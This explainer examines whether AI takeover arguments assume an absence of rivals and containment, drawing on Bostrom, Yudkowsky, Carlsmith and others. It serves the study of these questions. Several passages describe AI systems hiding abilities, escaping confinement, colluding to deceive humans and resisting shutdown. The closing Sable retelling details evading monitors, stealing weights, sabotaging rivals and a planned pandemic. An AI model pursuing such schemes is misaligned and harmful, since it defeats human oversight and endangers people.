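# Do AI takeover scenarios assume there are no rivals and no containment?

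## What a takeover scenario says

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over what happens on Earth and humans cannot take it back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing. Policy writers now mostly treat it as a form of "loss of control", a broader term that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies to advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A takeover is normally what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an active case, in which AI systems undermine their overseers, rather than a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

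Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible result. Others dismiss the idea, either because they expect AI never to become capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Critics also complain that takeover stories picture one AI system loose in a world without competitors or defences. Whether they are right depends on what the argument for takeover contains. In its usual form it has four steps:

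1. Developers build a highly capable AI system whose goals are not the ones they meant it to have.
2. Power would help the system reach those goals.
3. The system gets an opportunity to take power.
4. Nothing stops it.

Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument more finely, into six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build and afford powerful, goal-directed AI systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems that lack those goals but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the faulty systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and (6) that loss would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.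 The four steps cover the first five premises. The sixth is about how bad the loss would be, which has no bearing on rivals.

### Unintended goals and the use of power

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Training can produce such a system in at least two ways. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

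Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned, but nobody worries about that case. The takeover debate concerns more serious misalignment, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) defines as a model optimising for undesirable effects in the real world.

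Many scenarios also involve superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between humans and fieldmice. The period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is known as the takeoff, and is called fast or slow depending on its length. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually appeal to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The argument goes back to Good, whose version is reproduced in *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how a takeoff might go. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work would also design better machines. Rendall and colleagues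 add that AI can improve chips and chip production in the same way, as well as software. They also note the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

Such a system might seek power because money, computing hardware, influence and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this observation instrumental convergence. Thorstad thinks takeover arguments put too much weight on it. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A takeover argument has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That is a much stronger claim, and he finds the leading arguments for it unconvincing.

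Thorstad's objection is serious, but it doesn't depend on containment and would apply just as well to a system that nothing contained. The reasoning Thorstad attacks doesn't depend on rivals either. It concerns whether one system's training went wrong and whether power would serve that system's goals. An author can argue both points fully without mentioning competitors or containment.

### Opportunity and opposition

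Other actors start to matter once the system needs an opportunity to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of the setting where people deploy an AI system: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can access, and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing might create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere, whereas a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do either.

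An AI system with an opportunity to take over must also have reason to try. In a later essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to steal from her company by hacking into its payment system. Her decision depends on how likely she is to succeed, how bad failure would be, what she would have to do along the way, and how content she is with her job. An AI system faces a similar choice, and rivals and containment can make success less likely and failure worse. Carlsmith argues that much of the classic literature could skip this weighing because it concerned a system that was almost certain to win. He thinks this criticism partly applies to his own 2021 report.

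The philosopher Nick Bostrom named that winning position a decisive strategic advantage, which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as advantages sufficient for the holder to achieve "complete world domination". By definition, the holder can overcome all opposition, so anyone who claims that an AI system would have such an advantage is also making a claim about its rivals, whether or not they defend it.

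A holder who fully used the advantage could set up a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of the world. That agency could be a world government or a machine. The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" are looser. A unipolar world has one dominant AI system or project, and a multipolar world has several of comparable power. Developers can run many copies of one model, so counting AI systems requires a convention. Carlsmith counts each copy as a separate AI, but notes that copies are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals.

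*International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among the capabilities that loss of control would require, the ability to stop deployers and other actors from putting countermeasures in place. On that account, people do fight back, and the AI system has to be capable enough to beat them. Short retellings tend to leave this out. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the reasoning of public speakers on AI risk into chains of claims. In 14 chains from 12 speakers, misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. The summary of this pattern goes from growing capability, through self-preservation and resource acquisition, to an AI that "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity". Another pattern, found in six chains from four speakers, goes straight from an intelligence gap to human helplessness. Neither summary mentions a second developer, a second AI system or an army. The speakers may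 well have discussed all three elsewhere, but someone who heard only the short version could reasonably conclude that they had forgotten them.

### Who and what could stand in the way

Competing developers, other AI systems and states could all oppose, in different ways, an AI system that tried to take over. A competing developer can catch up, so that no single system stays far ahead. Carlsmith writes that unless AI development has already become centralised, the power of the leading AI systems at other projects will be rising quickly too. But competition also puts pressure on companies to spend less on safeguards.

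A takeover scenario with a single developer can still include many AI systems that might oppose the takeover. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligence to arrive in a company that already runs large numbers of slightly weaker models, some of which will have been improving the company's cybersecurity and testing its monitoring.

States have laws, intelligence services and armed force. Rendall and colleagues consider whether one state would attack a rival's AI programme, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, before that programme produced a decisive advantage. They find such an attack hard to imagine for now, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. States could also help a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues repeat a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that it might send its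 source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses how much rivals matter. It argues that a misaligned superintelligence, even one vastly stronger than humans, would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The analysis starts with humans who can credibly punish the superintelligence, then weakens their position in stages. First, the superintelligence is too strong to punish but still competes with rivals for what humans produce. Next, it has no rivals. In the bleakest case, it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

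Containment is separate from rivalry. It consists of measures that limit what a particular system can reach or do, such as isolation, restricted access, monitoring and shutdown, and a developer applies them to a system it knows it has. Society also has barriers that nobody built with AI in mind. These include courts, armies, people's suspicion when a stranger asks for a large transfer, and the need for parts, fuel and workers to run chip factories and power stations. Cloud companies also check who their customers are, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed identity checks among the hurdles to self-replication that AI models could not reliably clear as of February 2026. An AI system could escape from its developer's servers and still face all of these barriers, so evidence that containment fails does not by itself show that a takeover would succeed.

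*Paths to singleton* examines the wider barriers by considering why strong agents don't take everything from weak ones. Conquest takes a lot of resources and destroys much of the victim's value, since the most valuable resource is often the other person. Bystanders may also join forces to punish the aggressor. These restraints may not hold for AI. A system far stronger than each of its rivals might use few resources to conquer them one after another, then run copies of itself on the hardware it had seized.

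### Seven scenarios

By 2021 writers had described at least seven takeover scenarios. All of them involve broadly capable AI systems that make and carry out long-term plans. They differ in how fast AI improves, how many systems are involved and how humans lose control. The classic scenario, best known from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is the "brain in a box", in which a single system becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world much like today's. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described three of the others, Andrew Critch two and Daniel Kokotajlo one.

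| Scenario | Speed | AI systems | How humans lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | The system improves itself until nobody can oppose it |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Jump over several months | Several | The systems run whole industries and defend their factories; human resistance becomes futile |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Systems pursue crude targets, such as low reported crime, and human influence drains away with no clear turning point |
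| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Systems seize the sensors and feedback by which people judge them |
| Production web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Systems that maximise output use up resources that humans need to live |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Automated systems fail in a cascade during a war, disaster or cyberattack, and influence-seeking AI systems come out of it too entrenched to remove |
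| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Fast progress, no sudden jump | Many, then one | One system reinvests in itself until it can defeat all opposition |

Only two of the seven scenarios end with a single dominant system, and in Kokotajlo's the winner starts out among many competitors. Rivals also play a role in several of the others. In the flash economy, the AI systems agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting one another, and any state that tries to slow down falls behind economically. The first part of *What failure looks like* involves almost no seizure of power and is close to a passive loss of control.

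Specialists also took scenarios other than the single-system one seriously. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers at about that time and asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The respondents assigned an average probability of 16 per cent to the superintelligence scenario, 18 and 16 per cent to the two parts of *What failure looks like*, and 26 per cent to war and misuse combined. The rest went to other causes.

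This describes the debate as of 2021, and writers have added scenarios since. Still, most of the seven scenarios involve many AI systems, and humans lose control in all of them. Do takeover writers ignore rivals and barriers, do they argue that these wouldn't prevent a takeover, or are rivals and barriers irrelevant?

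## What it means to assume that nothing stands in the way

Critics who say that takeover arguments leave out the opposition may mean either barriers or rivals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes two people who were thinking of barriers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected people to turn the computers off, though by 2023 he did think AI posed an existential risk, mostly because of malicious users. Critics who are thinking of rivals complain that takeover writers begin with one AI system in control of everything, which they either derive from very rapid self-improvement or take for granted.

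Swoboda and colleagues restate the complaint about barriers as an argument with explicit premises, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe. Blake Richards and colleagues add that an AI system that depended on people for chips and energy would want to keep them alive, much as people want to keep the plants that produce their oxygen.

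The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives a reason to expect rivals as well. According to *Why They Disagree*, one of his premises is that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one can keep a decisive lead for long.

Leaving out the opposition isn't always a mistake. Its absence can play five different roles in a piece of writing:

1. A simplification. The author follows one AI system because ten would confuse the reader, and draws no conclusion from the missing nine.
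2. The condition of an if-then claim. "If one system gained a decisive strategic advantage, its goals would settle the future" can be true even if no system ever gains one.
3. A hidden premise. The author goes straight from "cleverer than any human" to "able to take over", without considering anyone who might help the humans.
4. A conclusion. The author starts with several competitors and argues that the leader would outgrow the others.
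5. Nothing at all. In the gradual scenarios of Christiano and Critch, many AI systems exist side by side and humans lose control anyway.

The criticism that a takeover scenario assumes nothing stands in the way is fair only if the assumption is hidden. A reader can check by adding opposition to the story, such as a second developer whose system is three months behind or a competent monitoring team, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument never relied on the absence of opposition. If it doesn't, the assumption is hidden unless the author gives a reason to expect the opposition to fail or says that the scenario sets it aside.

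Someone who argues poorly that rivals would fall behind still passes this test. Their mistake is different from assuming that nothing stands in the way, and critics should explain what is wrong with the argument instead of denying that it exists.

The condition in a conditional claim can turn into a hidden premise. An author might spend a chapter on what a system with a decisive strategic advantage would do, then estimate the risk of catastrophe as if some system were certain to get one. That estimate would be too high even if the chapter's reasoning were sound.

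Authors can also support one assumption with another. Suppose someone argues that there would be a single winner because AI would improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. The single winner is now a conclusion, but it depends on the improvement being fast compared with the leader's head start. If the author simply stipulates that speed, the single winner still rests on an assumption. Even very fast improvement would only put one project far ahead, and the author would still need to explain why the thousands of copies that the project runs would act as one agent.

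### Absence and insufficiency

The absence premise is the strongest possible claim about the opposition, that there are no rivals and no barriers. The insufficiency premise is the weaker claim that rivals and barriers exist but will not stop the AI system. Either premise would supply the last step of the takeover argument, which is that nothing stops the system.

A takeover argument therefore needs only the insufficiency premise. Pointing out that there are several leading AI companies, or that companies monitor their models, refutes the absence premise but not the argument. Arguing only that there is a serious risk of takeover requires an even weaker premise, that the opposition has a worrying chance of failing.

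Rendall and colleagues rely on the weaker premise but not the stronger one. Their paper begins with two rival superpowers, and they argue that the race between them makes loss of control more likely because each side has a reason to skimp on safety. They also suggest that competition with powerful misaligned systems could corrupt an AI system that began with the right goals. They call it a fallacy to think that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, and compare expecting humans to control one to expecting small children to control an adult. They argue that it would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown, and that it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

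This is an argument that the opposition would be insufficient, so it doesn't ignore the opposition. But it is incomplete, because it considers only humans facing a superintelligence on their own. Small children with another adult on their side would be in a much better position, so a complete argument also has to address defenders who have capable AI systems.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the checkpoints argument in a similar way, by disputing which checkpoints would work. They separate checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and doubt that the later ones would help much, because a superintelligence would be far better than humans at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and shape public opinion, so it would probably find resources without human help. They don't object to acting early. They point out that people who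 worry about existential risk also want humanity to use its opportunities to intervene, and they read the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as an attempt to do so.

The checkpoints argument has a hidden premise that the opposition would be sufficient, just as the takeover argument assumes it would be insufficient. A list of checkpoints shows only that people would have opportunities to intervene, not that they can prevent the catastrophe. They could miss an opportunity, disagree about whether to take it, or take it and fail.

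### Barriers that fail together

Even unreliable barriers can add up to good protection. Suppose an AI system has to get past five barriers to take over, each barrier fails half the time, and the failures are independent of one another. The probability that all five fail is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031,

so about 3% of attempts succeed. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several "independent and overlapping layers" of defence for general-purpose AI, so that if one fails the others still work. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which cut infections substantially in combination although none of them is fully effective alone.

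A lot depends on the word "independent". Now suppose that the five barriers share a weakness, such as a flaw in software that all of them run on, and that in 30% of cases this weakness makes all five fail together. To keep each barrier's overall failure rate at one half, each must fail 2/7 of the time in the remaining 70% of cases, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. If those remaining failures are independent, the probability that all five barriers fail is

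0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)⁵ ≈ 0.301.

About 30% of attempts now succeed, nearly ten times as many as before. Yet each barrier is exactly as reliable as it was, so engineers who tested them one at a time would find no difference between the two cases. The increase comes from correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a cause. In the example, once the first barrier has failed, the second fails 71% of the time. Once four have failed, the fifth fails 99% of the time and adds almost no protection.

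Repeated attempts also matter. With independent barriers, each attempt has a 3.1% chance of success, but the probability that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.031)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

When there is a shared weakness, the chance of a breach depends on how long the weakness lasts. If it is permanent, making twenty attempts instead of one raises the chance of a breach only from 30% to about 33%, because most of the risk lies in whether the weakness exists at all. If it comes and goes at random, with a new 30% chance on each attempt, at least one of the twenty attempts succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

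These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out most of what would matter in a real attempt. Defenders who catch an AI system trying to escape can repair the barrier it got through, switch the system off or warn other developers, so the second attempt may be much harder than the first. But the system may also learn from its failure. It may wait until a barrier is weakest, in which case the barrier's average failure rate matters less than its failure rate at that moment. A system that expects to fail may never try, and then the barriers work without anyone seeing them tested. The system might also find a route that avoids some of the barriers. The example fits rivals especially badly, because a rival, unlike a wall, can notice what is happening and respond.

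Still, the example shows that a takeover could be likely despite many barriers, since they may share a cause of failure. It could also be unlikely even if each barrier is weak, since five weak barriers can together stop 97% of attempts.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply this reasoning to the whole question of AI risk. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways that might happen. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, some powerful systems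 have goals that do give them a reason, but people can reliably detect and disable those systems.

Their subject is a little narrower than AI takeover. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but they don't count a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people free in their private lives, which would still be an AI takeover. They also consider a period of several thousand years, far longer than most of the debate covers.

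Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. To get a probability, they take the chance that the first layer fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and continue through all four. They then work out the result for several imaginary people:

| Who is estimating | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
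|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements about each layer multiply. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of working, and ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is at least 5%. In support, they calculate that if a plateau has an 80% chance of saving humanity, powerful AI arrives in the other 20% of cases, and alignment or oversight must then work at least three times out of four to keep the total risk below 5%.

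Multiplying the numbers doesn't assume that the layers are independent, because each number already takes the earlier failures into account. But this is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. A moderate optimist who writes 50% in every column is claiming that oversight would still have an even chance of working after alignment and both plateaus had failed. If those failures had a common cause, such as developers rushing, the chance could be much lower.

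Barriers get a good deal of attention in this scheme, since oversight is one of its four layers. Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to expect oversight to fail in the long run. Most safety techniques depend at some point on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Over thousands of years, even small risks accumulate. AI might help improve safety, but safety would not rise in step with danger, and a single bad period could be enough for oversight to fail. Finally, as long as powerful systems seem safe, researchers will go on to build more powerful ones, which adds risk.

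The argument depends heavily on the time span. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% every year, and each year is independent of the others, the total risk is about 63% over a thousand years but about 3% over thirty. The argument therefore gives a good reason to doubt that oversight will protect humanity forever, but a much weaker reason to expect oversight to fail against the first dangerous systems.

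Cappelen and colleagues say much less about rivals. Rivals first come up as an obstacle to a ban, because any developer that stops will see its competitors carry on. They return near the end in a "multipolar" survival story, in which misaligned AI systems fail to destroy humanity because they hold one another in a stable conflict. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a limiting case of oversight and say that their point about uneven progress applies to it too. That point was about whether safety research would keep up with new capabilities, so they need a further argument to show that several AI systems could not restrain one another for long. The point may still apply, since a balance of power can tip when one side makes a breakthrough. If rivals counted as a fifth layer with an even chance of working when the rest had failed, the moderate optimist's figure would fall from 6.25% to about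 3.1%.

Rivals and barriers also affect what counts as "extremely powerful". Cappelen and colleagues use the phrase for systems with the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. In a well-defended world that threshold would be higher, so AI systems would take longer to reach it and might never do so. The first premise therefore depends partly on how strong the rivals and barriers are, which is easy to overlook.

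They name the opposition, though, and argue that it would probably fail, so by the test set out above they do not assume that nothing stands in the way. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say only that it isn't clear that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also want to shift the burden of proof. Stories about how AI might destroy humanity are open to the objection that they are speculative. By starting with survival, they hope to make sceptics explain how humanity gets through, since survival stories may be just as speculative. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on their paper, describes this as reversing the usual procedure by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for the outcomes in which something saves it. The reversal is a fair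 reply to a sceptic who relies on rivals or an off switch without explaining how they would work. But it cannot settle how likely survival is, because someone who starts from destruction will overestimate the risk if they miss a way to survive, and someone who starts from survival will underestimate it if they miss a threat.

### What the two sides disagree about

People often leave premises unstated when they argue about AI risk in public, as one would expect if takeover arguments depended on hidden premises. *Why They Disagree*, a paper by three business-school researchers, used language models to analyse what guests said about AI risk in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately extracted the chains of claims, and a third combined the results. The models had to supply at least one missing premise for 76% of the 1,943 conclusions.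 Speakers left out about a third of their claims about cause and effect but only about a tenth of their factual claims. "A much more intelligent system would overcome any resistance" is a claim about cause and effect, so it is the kind of claim that speakers often leave unsaid.

These figures need some care because they cover every AI risk the guests discussed, including unemployment, and both optimists and pessimists. The models also filled gaps on the assumption that the speakers were coherent, so a missing premise is one the argument needs but the speaker may never have thought of. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

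The same researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked for the underlying disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. Of these, 40.1% were about cause and effect and 25.7% were about forecasts. Only 19.0% were about current facts, although current facts made up 38.6% of the premises. Another 11.1% were about values.

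Whether rival developers and safeguards exist today is a question of current fact, but whether they would stop a future AI system is a forecast and a claim about cause and effect. So the results are what one would expect if the two sides mostly disagreed about whether rivals and safeguards would be enough. This evidence is indirect, because the categories cover the whole debate about existential risk and aren't specific to disputes about rivals or containment.

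LeCun thinks people can manage the danger through gradual development and countermeasures. If an AI system tries to manipulate someone, he expects that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever, to block the attempt like a spam filter. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence permanently is as hopeless as building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would take the most complex software ever written, with no bugs for a century or more, and that a single existential failure would leave no second chance.

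*Why They Disagree* traces the dispute between Yampolskiy and LeCun to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about failures that nobody can undo. Yampolskiy says openly that his argument requires the first serious failure to be final, but it doesn't require a world without rivals. A failure is final only if nobody left can reverse it, and LeCun thinks that other AI systems could.

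## Scenarios built around one dominant system

Three works attract most of the complaints about missing rivals: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Each contains a passage in which one AI system defeats humanity and no rival of similar strength gets in its way. But all three works also discuss rivals elsewhere, so it is unfair to judge them by those passages alone.

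### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom opens his sixth chapter by supposing that a superintelligent agent exists and that, for some reason, it aims to control the world. He asks whether it could succeed, and answers partly with a takeover story in four phases:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own design, at first with a lot of help from them.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, takes over the work from them and becomes superintelligent.
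3. Covert preparation. The system makes a long-term plan while hiding its abilities and its aims. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks them into connecting it to the internet or hacks its way out. It then gathers money and computing power.
4. Overt implementation. The system is now strong enough to act openly. It might begin with a strike that kills humanity and destroys any automated systems capable of intelligent opposition.

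Bostrom's scenario includes some opposition, since the system may start in confinement and may have to destroy other machines that could fight back. But he mentions those machines in only half a sentence, and no competing developer appears.

Bostrom discusses competing developers in the previous chapter, where he asks whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. In past technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and spaceflight, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, with none far ahead. For speeds in between, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible. He expects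 any takeoff to be explosive, which the economist Robin Hanson disputes.

Bostrom also asks whether the winner would use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. Human organisations may hold back because they fear failure, have moral scruples or can't rely on their own members. Bostrom argues that an AI system might have none of these reasons.

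Bostrom's eleventh chapter considers worlds in which many superintelligent agents compete. If machines can do all work more cheaply than people, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. He compares human workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. People who owned capital might live well, at least for a time. He also doubts that such a world would stay multipolar, because one agent might pull ahead after a later breakthrough, or the leading powers might merge by treaty. Competition among AI systems therefore gives humanity little protection in his account, although much of the harm is economic and closer to a passive loss of control than to a takeover.

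In the book's four-phase story, Bostrom assumes there are no rivals. He explicitly supposes a superintelligence and asks what it could do. In the chapter on decisive strategic advantage, he instead reaches the absence of rivals as a conclusion, which holds only if the takeoff is short compared with the leader's head start. Critics can reasonably dispute his view of takeoff speed, but he does take other developers into account.

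In the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether doom is the default outcome. He combines three claims: the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, its final goals could be almost anything, and most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources. Doom is the default only if such an advantage is likely, and that depends on his argument about how quickly AI would become superintelligent. Readers who cite the chapter as proof that superintelligence leads to doom, but leave out that argument, are assuming the advantage without saying so.

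### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. His *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, to kill everyone. At least seven of them involve other developers or other AI systems.

Entry 2 is the passage that looks most like a world without rivals. Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, receives proteins in return and persuades or bribes someone to mix them. The mixture becomes a tiny factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. The only possible opponents are humans, who don't know that anything is happening. No other AI system screens the DNA order or looks for the machines.

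Yudkowsky introduces competitors in entry 4, where he explains why the world can't simply decide not to build AGI. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so even if every powerful developer held back, weaker ones would eventually build it. The argument is short and reasonable. He also predicts, without supporting the numbers, that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

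In entry 5, he applies the same reasoning to a cautious developer, arguing that building only weak, safe systems does nothing to stop a competitor from destroying the world a few months later. He therefore concludes in entry 6 that someone with an early, well-aligned AGI must carry out a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI, though he says he doesn't advocate it.

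Yudkowsky therefore assumes that rival developers exist and treats them as a source of danger, because any one of them could build a system that kills everyone. He mostly leaves out the possibility that other developers could use their own AI systems to defend against the first dangerous one.

Yudkowsky comes closest to addressing that possibility in entry 7, where he claims that no AI system is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to prevent others from destroying the world. His first reason is that nobody he knows of has managed to name an act by such a system that would be enough. His second is that preventing anyone else from creating AGI would take a great deal of power, because the people to be stopped are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. The second reason has some force. But both concern a single act that solves the whole problem, and defenders might instead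 use AI for many smaller jobs, such as finding software flaws, screening DNA orders and monitoring other AI systems. Researchers who expect slower progress tend to think along these lines. They hope that well-behaved projects, with help from their AI systems, can stay ahead of the others and catch failures early. Many of Yudkowsky's disagreements with them arise because he expects faster progress and a harder alignment problem.

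He discusses several superintelligences coexisting in entries 34 and 35. In entry 34, he imagines twenty with different goals and says that they would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He mostly asserts this outcome, calling it natural and obvious, but he does give a reason why humans would be left out, which is that they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In entry 35, he gives an argument, using an example in which one AI system checks another's designs. The two have different secret goals, but the designer can commit to sharing the universe with the checker in return for approval. If the checker can verify that commitment, both do better by deceiving the humans. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to these two entries, describes an ideal form of this bargain in which the systems read one another's code, negotiate shares of the future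 and adopt a common set of goals.

Yudkowsky's list thus contains an argument, not just an assumption, that other superintelligences with their own goals would not provide effective opposition. He gives much less support for the claim that weaker AI systems that remain on humanity's side would also fail to do so, and the scenario in entry 2 works as written only if nobody has such a system watching.

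### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI system called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company named Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to solve hard math problems. Sable has humanlike long-term memory, gets better when it runs on more machines, and reasons in vectors of numbers, whereas earlier systems reasoned in human language. AI in Context's notes on a video version of the story, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list this kind of reasoning among several abilities that the most powerful current models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years.

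About an hour into the run, Sable's reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer reliably recognise thoughts about escape. Sable can't reach the internet, so it repeats certain thoughts while it solves problems, expecting Galvanic to train later versions on its successful reasoning. Galvanic does so, and the training prepares future copies to hide their abilities and work together. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies steal Sable's weights and acquire 2,000 GPUs where a copy can run unobserved.

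Sable, the AI system in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, has its own alignment problem. It can't yet make itself much smarter, because retraining would change its goals. Instead, it secretly replaces the weights of Galvanic's next product, Sable-mini, with weights it designed. After the release, copies of Sable-mini spend two months collecting money and influence through scams, remote jobs and friendships with lonely people.

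Three months later, Sable works mainly against its rivals. It corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks are not connected to the outside world. Because competing AI systems are still a threat, Sable looks for a way to weaken humanity without destroying the factories and power stations it needs. It designs a virus that causes cancer about a month after a mild illness.

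The pandemic also weakens the competition. Treating a patient takes an hour of analysis by Sable-mini, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, many of whom had attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread. Robots run by Sable take over the work of the dead. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, when little opposition remains, Sable learns enough about its own workings to improve itself safely and quickly becomes a superintelligence.

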